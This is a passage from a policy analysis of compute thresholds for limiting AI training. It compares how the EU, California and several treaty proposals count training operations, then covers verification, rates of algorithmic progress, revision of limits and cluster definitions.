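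Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes the broadest rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. He would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through any AI systems that supplied its training data. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input. The table compares his rule with three others. The California column follows the definition in Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

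| Work | EU guidelines | California | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Excluded if other models could use the data | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counts |
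| Training models that are later merged | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts, with shared parts counted once | Counts |
| Discarded attempts | Mostly excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded if a human rejected them |

All four rules count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can now make up a larger share of the total than they used to. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning added only about 1% to the computation used for Llama's pre-training, whereas DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the computation for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training.

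The operations used in reinforcement learning are easy to undercount. The model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six more to learn from it. The usual formula counts only the learning, so it misses a quarter of the operations even if the developer uses every attempt, and more than three quarters if the model learns from only one attempt in ten. The most extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ to learn from the move, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

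One proposal would save effort by letting developers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This is harmless if developers only have to report their operations, but under a ceiling it would allow a run up to 25% larger than the limit.

**Synthetic data.** Erben and colleagues would leave out the operations used to generate reusable synthetic data because a developer can buy the data, store it and train several models on it, and because an auditor can't easily tell which texts a machine wrote. They also don't want to penalize a company for generating data that its competitor buys. The European Commission's guidelines include these operations, citing the AI Act's preamble, which names synthetic data generation as part of training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the guidelines count the operations used to generate all 100.

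The Commission's version is better for a limit, since writing the training data can take nearly twenty times as much computation as the training, as in the example above. Its exception for public data is a weakness, because a developer could publish the trillion tokens and cut its counted computation from 85% of the threshold to 4%, though its rivals could then use the data too.

Distillation is the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output. The European guidelines count the smaller model's training but not the larger one's, so a model can gain abilities through a series of earlier models without the FLOP used to produce those abilities counting toward its total. Aguirre's rule closes this gap but is the hardest to apply, because the developer may have bought access to the larger model from a company that keeps its training computation secret. Much of the public internet also now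 contains text written by AI systems, and a strict reading of the rule would add the training of those systems to the total for any model trained on that text. New York's 2025 bill used a simpler test, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computation.

**Merged models.** Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, each with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and uses them as the starting point for one mixture-of-experts model. The European guidelines add up the ten runs and get 9 × 10²⁵. For this kind of combination, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest run, which puts the model just under the EU threshold. They acknowledge that developers could hide FLOP this way but see no evidence that any do. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hide FLOP under a ban, so adding the runs is safer, even if it sometimes overstates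 what the combined model can do.

Splitting work between companies creates a similar problem. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama, a third is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If five companies in turn each added 30% to the model they received, the total computation would grow 3.7-fold without any of them crossing the one-third threshold. The guidelines count work that others do on the original developer's behalf, but a regulator would have to prove the arrangement. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

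**Discarded attempts.** Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024, as the previous section described, and most of the remainder falls outside every rule in the table. The European Commission exempts experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. That is sensible, since one failed experiment may help several later models. But a developer could also train several large models, release the best and report only that run. Under Aguirre's rule, the rejected attempts would count if a program chose the best model, but not if a person did. Developers are likely to automate more of this work, so the total under his rule would grow even if they ran the same experiments.

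A treaty could avoid many of these arguments by applying the limit to every large run, including those whose models the developer throws away. It would still need a rule for models assembled from several smaller runs.

### When the number is known

A developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, but only roughly until shortly before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months before training, when the developer is planning its infrastructure. Two to six weeks before, small test runs give a better figure. In the last two weeks, the developer fixes the design and commits the chips, and can then estimate the total with confidence. It knows the exact number only when the run ends, typically two to six months later.

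Breakdowns during a training run are a fairly small problem. During Llama's training, a chip failed about every three hours, but by one estimate this reduced utilization by only about 1%.

The European Commission asks developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Developers that expect to stay below the threshold have to keep tracking the total, because operations used in later work on the model count toward it. A model that finished pre-training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ if reinforcement learning then took the same share as in DeepSeek's R1.

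Under a reporting rule, discovering late that a training run exceeded the threshold only delays a report, but under a ban, the forbidden model already exists by then and someone may have copied it. A treaty should therefore require the developer to declare a planned total of operations, leave a margin between that total and the limit, and stop if a running count reaches the limit. Inspectors would need to see that count during the run.

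Some developers may stop training in separate runs and update one model continuously. The European guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, so the operation count would only rise. That prevents a developer from resetting the count with each update, but if exceeding a limit were banned, even routine maintenance would eventually become illegal.

### Checking a declared run

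Erben and colleagues would first have the regulator compare two counts of a training run's operations. The developer reports the chips, hours and utilization for one count and the parameters and tokens for the other. Because counts made honestly can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues would treat only an implausible gap, such as a factor of ten, as evidence of a violation.

This comparison catches only careless cheating. If Meta had divided both its tokens and its chip-hours by five, it would have reported 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama. The two figures would have agreed as well as the true ones do, and both would have been under the EU threshold. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't detect such fraud, because the developer supplies all the numbers.

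A regulator therefore needs somebody else to provide a figure for the number of operations. The electricity used during the run gives a rough third estimate, and cloud companies' billing records give an upper bound. But according to the study, about three quarters of the world's data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

A regulator can also test the finished model. Models trained with more computation generally perform better, so a model that performs far better than expected from its declared FLOP is worth investigating. I would not base an accusation on this, because the developer may have found a better method, which is legal.

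 The result is a reason to ask for the records, and a developer that expected the test could train its model to score badly.

The choice of boundary affects which of these checks will work. A hardware count reveals less about a developer's methods, which is why Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation, but it includes everything the chips did. If the law exempts certain techniques, inspectors need details of the model and its training data to separate the exempt work from the rest, so each exemption makes the inspection more intrusive. A rule that counts all the work on a declared cluster from the start of the run to the release of the model would be cruder but much easier to check.

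### Finding a run that nobody declared

Agreement between two formulas doesn't help if the developer never reports the training run. The regulator must first find out who could have carried it out. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Chip sellers could report large sales, and protected whistleblowers could report what the records leave out.

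The 2023 US order required companies to report clusters with a peak of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a cluster takes about a month to reach the order's training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It reaches Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, and a cluster a tenth of the size reaches it in about a month. An inventory of clusters meant to enforce the European threshold would therefore have to include much smaller ones.

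The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a regulator can start from the products on sale and ask how their makers trained them. Treaty inspectors could not do this with a government that secretly trained a model for its own use, because there would be no product to start from. To rule out such a run, they would have to find every large site and account for its chip-hours.

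Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. Logs kept by the chips could eventually reveal both false and missing declarations, but the researchers note that this would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

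## Whether compute still tracks dangerous capability, and how to revise a limit

An inspectorate could count every operation correctly and still miss a dangerous model if developers no longer needed much computation to make one. Developers get more out of each operation every year, so a fixed limit loosens over time. This weakens limits on single training runs the most, and limits on chips, power and chip-hours somewhat less.

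### What more computation buys

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability. No single test can do this, because weak models all fail a hard test and strong models all pass an easy one. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests using this formula:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Software then finds the values that best fit all the scores. It uses no information about training computation, which means the researchers could compare capability with computation afterwards. They found a roughly straight line:

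**C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. At the average k of 0.168, ten times as much computation raises a model's capability score by about 0.39, slightly more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

Doubling the computation adds about 0.12. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so they gained 0.12 in about two and a half months. A drafter should so worry less about a twofold difference in how inspectors count operations than about leaving the limit unchanged for several years.

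Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would have risen by about 0.3 a year, more than half of that yearly gain, even if training computation had stayed constant. The figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

The scaling record consists of average scores over many tests, whereas a treaty is concerned with a few dangerous abilities. Erben and colleagues report that computation predicts average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one task. The record is therefore good evidence for a FLOP limit meant to restrain generally capable systems, but weaker evidence for one meant to stop models from helping to design a pathogen.

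The strongest models still come from companies with a lot of hardware. That supports limits on total capacity at least as much as limits on single runs, because these companies use most of their R&D computing for work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A company with few chips would have trouble making such advances, whatever the size of its final run.

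### Strong models from smaller runs

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known exception to the rule that better models need bigger training runs. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computation than GPT-4.5's.

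Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling just below GPT-4.5's total would have forbidden that model but permitted its more capable successor, which used less compute.

OpenAI did this by spending more on post-training, the work that follows pre-training, and especially on reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

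The finding is a weaker objection to limits on chips, power or chip-hours. OpenAI probably used more computing in total for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its projected spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An allowance of chip-hours would have counted those experiments.

GPT-5 may also turn out to be a temporary exception. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training computation, it would match it in eight months. Further growth would then make total runs larger again. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5. Fithian's description of GPT-6 Astra's training fits that forecast if the chips were as fast as B300s, which would put the run above 10²⁷ FLOP. If they were as fast as H100s, the ranges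 of estimated computation for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.5 overlap.

Capable models trained with relatively little compute are a more lasting problem for a limit on training-run operations. Scher and colleagues count DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, among the near-frontier models of 2025. Both are below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, because open models small enough for a personal computer follow frontier models so closely. Once people have downloaded a model, a limit on training comes too late to keep it from them, but a limit on chips can still restrict how many copies they run.

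Distillation helps smaller models catch up with larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a larger language model, with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But distillation only transfers abilities that a larger model already has. A worldwide ban on large runs would stop developers from training stronger models to distill, though they could still distill existing ones.

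Every limit on training becomes weaker when models reason for longer during use. Limits on chip-hours, power or the stock of chips still apply to this extra computation, as long as they cover inference.

### How quickly the required computation falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same capability. Their central estimates range from about a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

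By the best-known estimate, the pre-training computation a language model needs to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper that fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly reduction is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The paper leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

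Ho and colleagues' newer estimate is about sixfold a year. They measured k using three families of Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. They then attributed any improvement k couldn't explain to better methods or data. The three families gave central estimates of factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and with statistical error the range is 1 to 50. They are suspicious of the highest estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

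The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also wrote their draft agreement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year by the median line and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

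The lines in the full post differ widely, with one falling twofold a year and another 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 had exaggerated the result. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is, but still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one level of capability. The MIRI author expected 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

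MIRI's figures measure catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can distill existing models and already know the goal is achievable. The catch-up rate is the right one for a limit meant to keep more actors from reaching a capability that somebody already has. The frontier rate matters more for a limit meant to keep everyone from going beyond today's best models, but nobody can measure it directly because it depends on what earlier developers would have achieved with far larger runs than they attempted.

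Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of training runs. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains grow with scale in this way, developers held to small runs would benefit less from new methods, and a low limit would itself slow progress. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so they are weak evidence about runs near that limit.

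Epoch AI's newsletter author guesses a rate of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says the number might change from day to day. A treaty should not treat any of these rates as constant.

### Working out a revised threshold

To keep covering the same capability, a threshold has to fall as fast as the computation that the capability requires:

**new threshold = old threshold ÷ (yearly rate)^years**

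The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows how many H100s could finish a run at the two-year threshold in 100 days, at 40% utilization. A run at the original threshold would need about 2,900.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Threshold after 1 year | Threshold after 2 years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 paper | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
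| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 80 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI author's guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 29 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 11 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The last row implies that one chip could reproduce in about three months what 2,900 chips did two years earlier, which is hard to believe. A rate measured from a few models over a year or two probably won't continue for long. But even at 6-fold, a violator would need only a few server racks, and hidden sites of that size are very hard to find.

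If the parties instead left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years of 6-fold annual efficiency gains a permitted run could achieve what had once taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far below the size of Grok 4's training run.

Some regulators have good reason to raise a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European one to 10²⁶ operations because they want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and older, less worrying models now exceed 10²⁵. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with them would rise from 10²⁵ to about 2 × 10²⁶ in two years. If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell sixfold a year, a threshold that tracked that capability would instead drop to 2.8 × 10²³, roughly 700 times lower than the first. The parties have to decide whether the threshold should track the largest runs or a fixed capability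 before they ask experts for a number.

Erben and colleagues add that society may learn to defend itself against a capability, which would justify a higher threshold. This argument applies better to hacking, where defenders can use the same models to fix weaknesses, than to a system that escapes human control.

### Who changes the number, and when

A fixed schedule is the simplest way to revise a limit. The treaty could divide the threshold by 6 every year without further negotiation, and developers would know years ahead what they could train. But any error in the divisor compounds. If the right divisor is 3, the limit will be four times too strict after two years and 32 times too strict after five. If it is 16, the limit will be seven times too loose after two years.

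**A technical body** could instead revise the limit in response to evidence. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent body of experts that would assess progress continuously, with formal reviews twice a year. It could publish the range in which it expects to set future thresholds, so that a change wouldn't surprise developers halfway through a run. The body would need a budget for its own experiments, because evidence about efficiency at the frontier is expensive and developers may disclose results selectively to influence the threshold.

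Rival states may also deadlock over revising a limit. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, under a council led by the United States and China. If either country can block a reduction, the threshold could stay the same while better algorithms make the limit looser.

**Tests of capability** could automatically trigger a change to a compute limit. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes that US government evaluators continuously test what people can do with particular combinations of data, algorithms and hardware. If the tests showed that a group of mid-range chips was enough to find software vulnerabilities automatically, the Commerce Department would immediately update its thresholds. The tests would have to measure whether a system can carry out a dangerous task, whereas an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction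 Proxy, mostly measures whether it knows relevant facts.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the most direct way to tie a limit to danger, but a test can only detect a capability after someone has built a system that has it. Tests of the general pace of progress could give earlier warning, though with many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of improvement and could usually detect it within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When they applied the method to real models, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in the spring of 2024, just short of the twofold change they were looking for, so it would not have triggered a treaty that required a doubling.

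A sensible treaty would lower the compute threshold every year by default, so that a deadlock couldn't loosen the limit. A technical body could slow or speed up the schedule, but it would have to cut the threshold at once if a model trained below it passed an agreed test of dangerous capability. Because the pace of progress can raise false alarms, it should trigger only an early review.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit certain research into better algorithms, because those improvements are what make revisions to the limit necessary. Their limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and if algorithmic efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a developer could match R1 within that limit about nine months after R1's release. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. However, ideas are much harder to count than chips, and a ban on research would be more intrusive than the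 checks needed at a data center.

### When AI agents do the research

In September 2026 Anthropic described tens of thousands of AI research agents running at once. A limit on training runs doesn't count their work, because each agent is an already trained model doing inference. But if the agents find better algorithms, a developer can train a stronger model within the same FLOP limit.

Suppose 30,000 agents use the 70 GB model from the memory section, and each needs 1 GB for its cache. One H100 can hold the model and ten caches, so the agents need 3,000 H100s and about 5 MW. The same chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days. A FLOP limit would treat the two uses completely differently, while limits on chips, power and total chip-hours would count them equally.

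Frontier models are probably larger, and agents that work on long tasks need bigger caches, so the real figure could be many times higher. But it would still be a small share of a large company's hardware. A cap on total capacity would have to be quite strict to reduce the number of agents much.

How much this matters depends on what limits research. Economists and AI researchers describe the returns to research with a number r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated research could keep speeding itself up even without more hardware. A writer for Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. He thinks some are too low because they assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, but that most are too high because they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. On balance, he considers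 runaway progress less likely than he used to.

If AI agents need larger training runs to get the full benefit of their discoveries, a FLOP limit on single runs would slow automated research as well. If they don't, limiting only single runs would not restrict the main source of progress. The parties can't tell in advance which is true, so a treaty meant to restrain automated research should also limit total computing capacity, including the capacity used for inference and experiments.

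### The case that computation is a failing proxy

Gupta and Reddie think that US policy has relied on computation because officials can count it, and that officials never settled what they wanted to prevent. One of their two objections is strategic, that dangerous systems may need little computation. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on Nvidia boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China created a dataset for training software to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Chemists' drug-discovery software can be repurposed to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

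Their other objection is political. Because the government never defined the harm, officials could withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule by citing its burden on industry and diplomacy, without discussing the weapons it was meant to keep out of reach.

The military examples show that no limit on large-scale computing will prevent every dangerous use of AI. A FLOP threshold low enough to cover a small target-recognition model would also cover almost all machine learning, and chip and power limits have the same problem. But these examples are not an argument against a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because nobody expects a target-recognition model to design its own successor.

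Gupta and Reddie also cite Chinese language models, including R1, trained on chips that complied with US export rules. These models are more relevant to a treaty, though their developers could train them partly because the rules allowed the H800 for a year. R1's training also used about four times the compute that Scher and colleagues' limit would allow.

Heim and Koessler respond to critics of compute thresholds by proposing that the thresholds serve only as a first filter. This deals well with the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since evaluators can examine those and clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never passes them to evaluators. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, though this still depends on someone noticing the model first.

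Gupta and Reddie are closer to Heim and Koessler than their paper's title suggests. Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds and adjust them according to tests, while Heim and Koessler would use tests to decide what happens to a model above the threshold. Neither approach is enough for a ban on large training runs, because the drafters have to set the limit before there is a model to test. They can justify a FLOP limit only as a cautious bet on the relationship between computation and general capability, and they should expect to revise it at least once a year.

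## Combining limits on chips, clusters and training runs

A cap on training FLOP alone, even one that the parties lower every year, lets a country own enough chips to break it within days, and a cap on chips alone lets their owner use them for a year on one very large training run. Most drafters therefore combine several limits. The total stock of chips determines how soon a country could finish a forbidden run if it left the agreement. The size of the largest permitted cluster determines how fast one site can train, and therefore how long inspectors have to notice a forbidden run. A limit on the training run restricts the resulting model.

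### Three caps in the 2015 Iran deal

The nuclear deal that Iran concluded with six other governments in 2015 combined limits on centrifuges, enrichment levels and stockpiles. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, a bomb typically needs about 90%, and centrifuges raise the share step by step. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, for ten years. For 15 years, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power-station fuel, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. American officials expected these caps to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

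A rough calculation shows why the Iran nuclear deal needed to limit centrifuges, the uranium stockpile and the enrichment level together. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each old centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed a little over a year. But most of the work goes into enriching uranium to the first few percent. With a large stock of 3.67% uranium, Iran would have had only about 1,500 units left to do, which would have taken the same centrifuges four months. With enough 20% uranium, it would have taken them about a month.

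In an AI agreement, chips correspond to centrifuges, and the limit on a training run corresponds roughly to the limit on enrichment. The closest thing to a uranium stockpile is the models developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Anyone who starts from one of these can skip most of the training. The draft agreement therefore bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

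The caps lengthened Iran's breakout time only while Iran observed them. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

### The numbers in four proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give numerical thresholds. One of the four, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would put all frontier AI development under a single international institution.

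| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Banned further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Run that needs monitoring, a license or registration | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Banned speed | No figure | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | No figure |
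| Speed that needs monitoring or a license | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | No figure |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure often used in regulatory proposals and describe crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, so it is more an example than a firm demand. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, applies to running a model and restricts the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs. His hardware threshold is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a fast-linked cluster above that would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

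The limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand because they were meant to stop different things. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was larger than any run known when he proposed it in 2025, so it would have stopped only further growth. GPT-6 Astra's run may since have exceeded that limit. MIRI's limit is below the compute used to train some models that developers had already released.

None of the four gives a number for a country's whole stock of chips, and at MIRI's threshold such a number would be hard to use. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China could, on paper, perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 40 minutes. For that to take a year, the country could keep only about 80 H100s. Scher and colleagues accept that the breakout time is short with the existing chips, and that scrapping the chips and their factories could lengthen it to a decade or more. They would keep the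 chips so that people can run today's models, and rely on monitoring instead. They would also gather the chips into declared sites, where other parties could more easily disable them, and let the agreement's council cap yearly production so that nobody builds up a surplus before leaving.

### Testing whether the limits fit together

A drafter can check a pair of limits with one division:

**shortest time to reach the run limit = FLOP limit ÷ speed limit**

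If the answer is less time than inspectors need to notice a run and respond, the speed limit adds little protection. If it is several years, the speed limit provides most of the protection, because developers rarely want to wait that long for a model.

The table applies the test to the three proposals that set both kinds of limit. The MIRI row uses Scher and colleagues' own assumptions of 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which give 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The other rows use the speed limits as stated.

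| Pair of limits | FLOP | FLOP/s | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, ban | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 3.2 years |
| Miotti, license | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 116 days |
| Aguirre, registration and permission | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 116 days |
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 7.3 days |
| MIRI, ban on further training | 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 73 days |
| MIRI, ban on new models | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |

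Miotti's speed limit restricts training much more tightly than the headline figure of 10²⁷ FLOP does. A cluster at the permitted peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization for 100 days, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At the same utilization, the cluster would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The example run from the first section needed 145,000 H100s, with a combined peak about 14 times the permitted speed.

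The 116 days for Aguirre's ban are less meaningful because his 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit applies to how fast an AI system runs after training. A company could run several separate systems, each under that limit, in a data center ten times as fast, and the limit would not stop it from using the whole data center for training. The thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s are a better test because both apply to training. Keep the Future Human notes that a cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in several months. A developer just under the hardware threshold would therefore need about four months at full speed, or nearly ten at 40% utilization, to reach the training size that requires registration.

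Al Ramiah and colleagues quote two figures from regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster. The two would work badly together as bans, because a cluster running at its limit would reach the training-run limit in 28 hours. They could still work as separate triggers for scrutiny.

MIRI's paired limits on cluster size and training are weakest for existing models. An undeclared site of 16 chips needs two years to train a forbidden new model, but only 73 days to do a forbidden amount of further training on an existing one. The draft requires each party to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days, so the whole run could fit between two updates.

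The result also depends on the number format. MIRI's definition lets drafters express 16 H100s as a total in TPP. Under that total, an owner who switched from 8-bit to 4-bit training, with chips designed for it, could do twice as many operations per second, which would shorten the two years to one.

### What counts as a cluster

A limit on computing speed has to define which chips it counts together. If it counted only the chips in one building, an owner could get around it by connecting them to chips in the building next door.

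Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. A cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of speed or memory has to be in a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed this threshold, even if no cable connects them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so people with a gaming computer at home wouldn't form a cluster by accident.

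An inspector can check the first two conditions with a floor plan and a look at the cables. The third condition, like the American rule on "linked data centers", depends on what the chips are doing. It makes a secret network of small sites illegal, but an inspector visiting one of those sites would see only a permitted number of chips and an ordinary internet connection.

Chips could also enforce a cluster limit themselves. Keep the Future Human describes chips that can communicate only with other chips on an approved list, which caps the size of any group. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a similar "fixed set" of chips. They also discuss using slower cables between groups, which data centers could install without waiting for new hardware. Both ideas depend on chips having to exchange data quickly to train a large model together.

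### Training across distant sites

That assumption was safer a few years ago. When training is spread over several groups of chips, each group usually holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their changes to keep the copies identical, which requires sending an enormous amount of data between them.

In 2023 researchers introduced DiLoCo, a training method in which each group of chips takes many steps alone before the groups combine their results. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives the example of combining them once every 100 steps.

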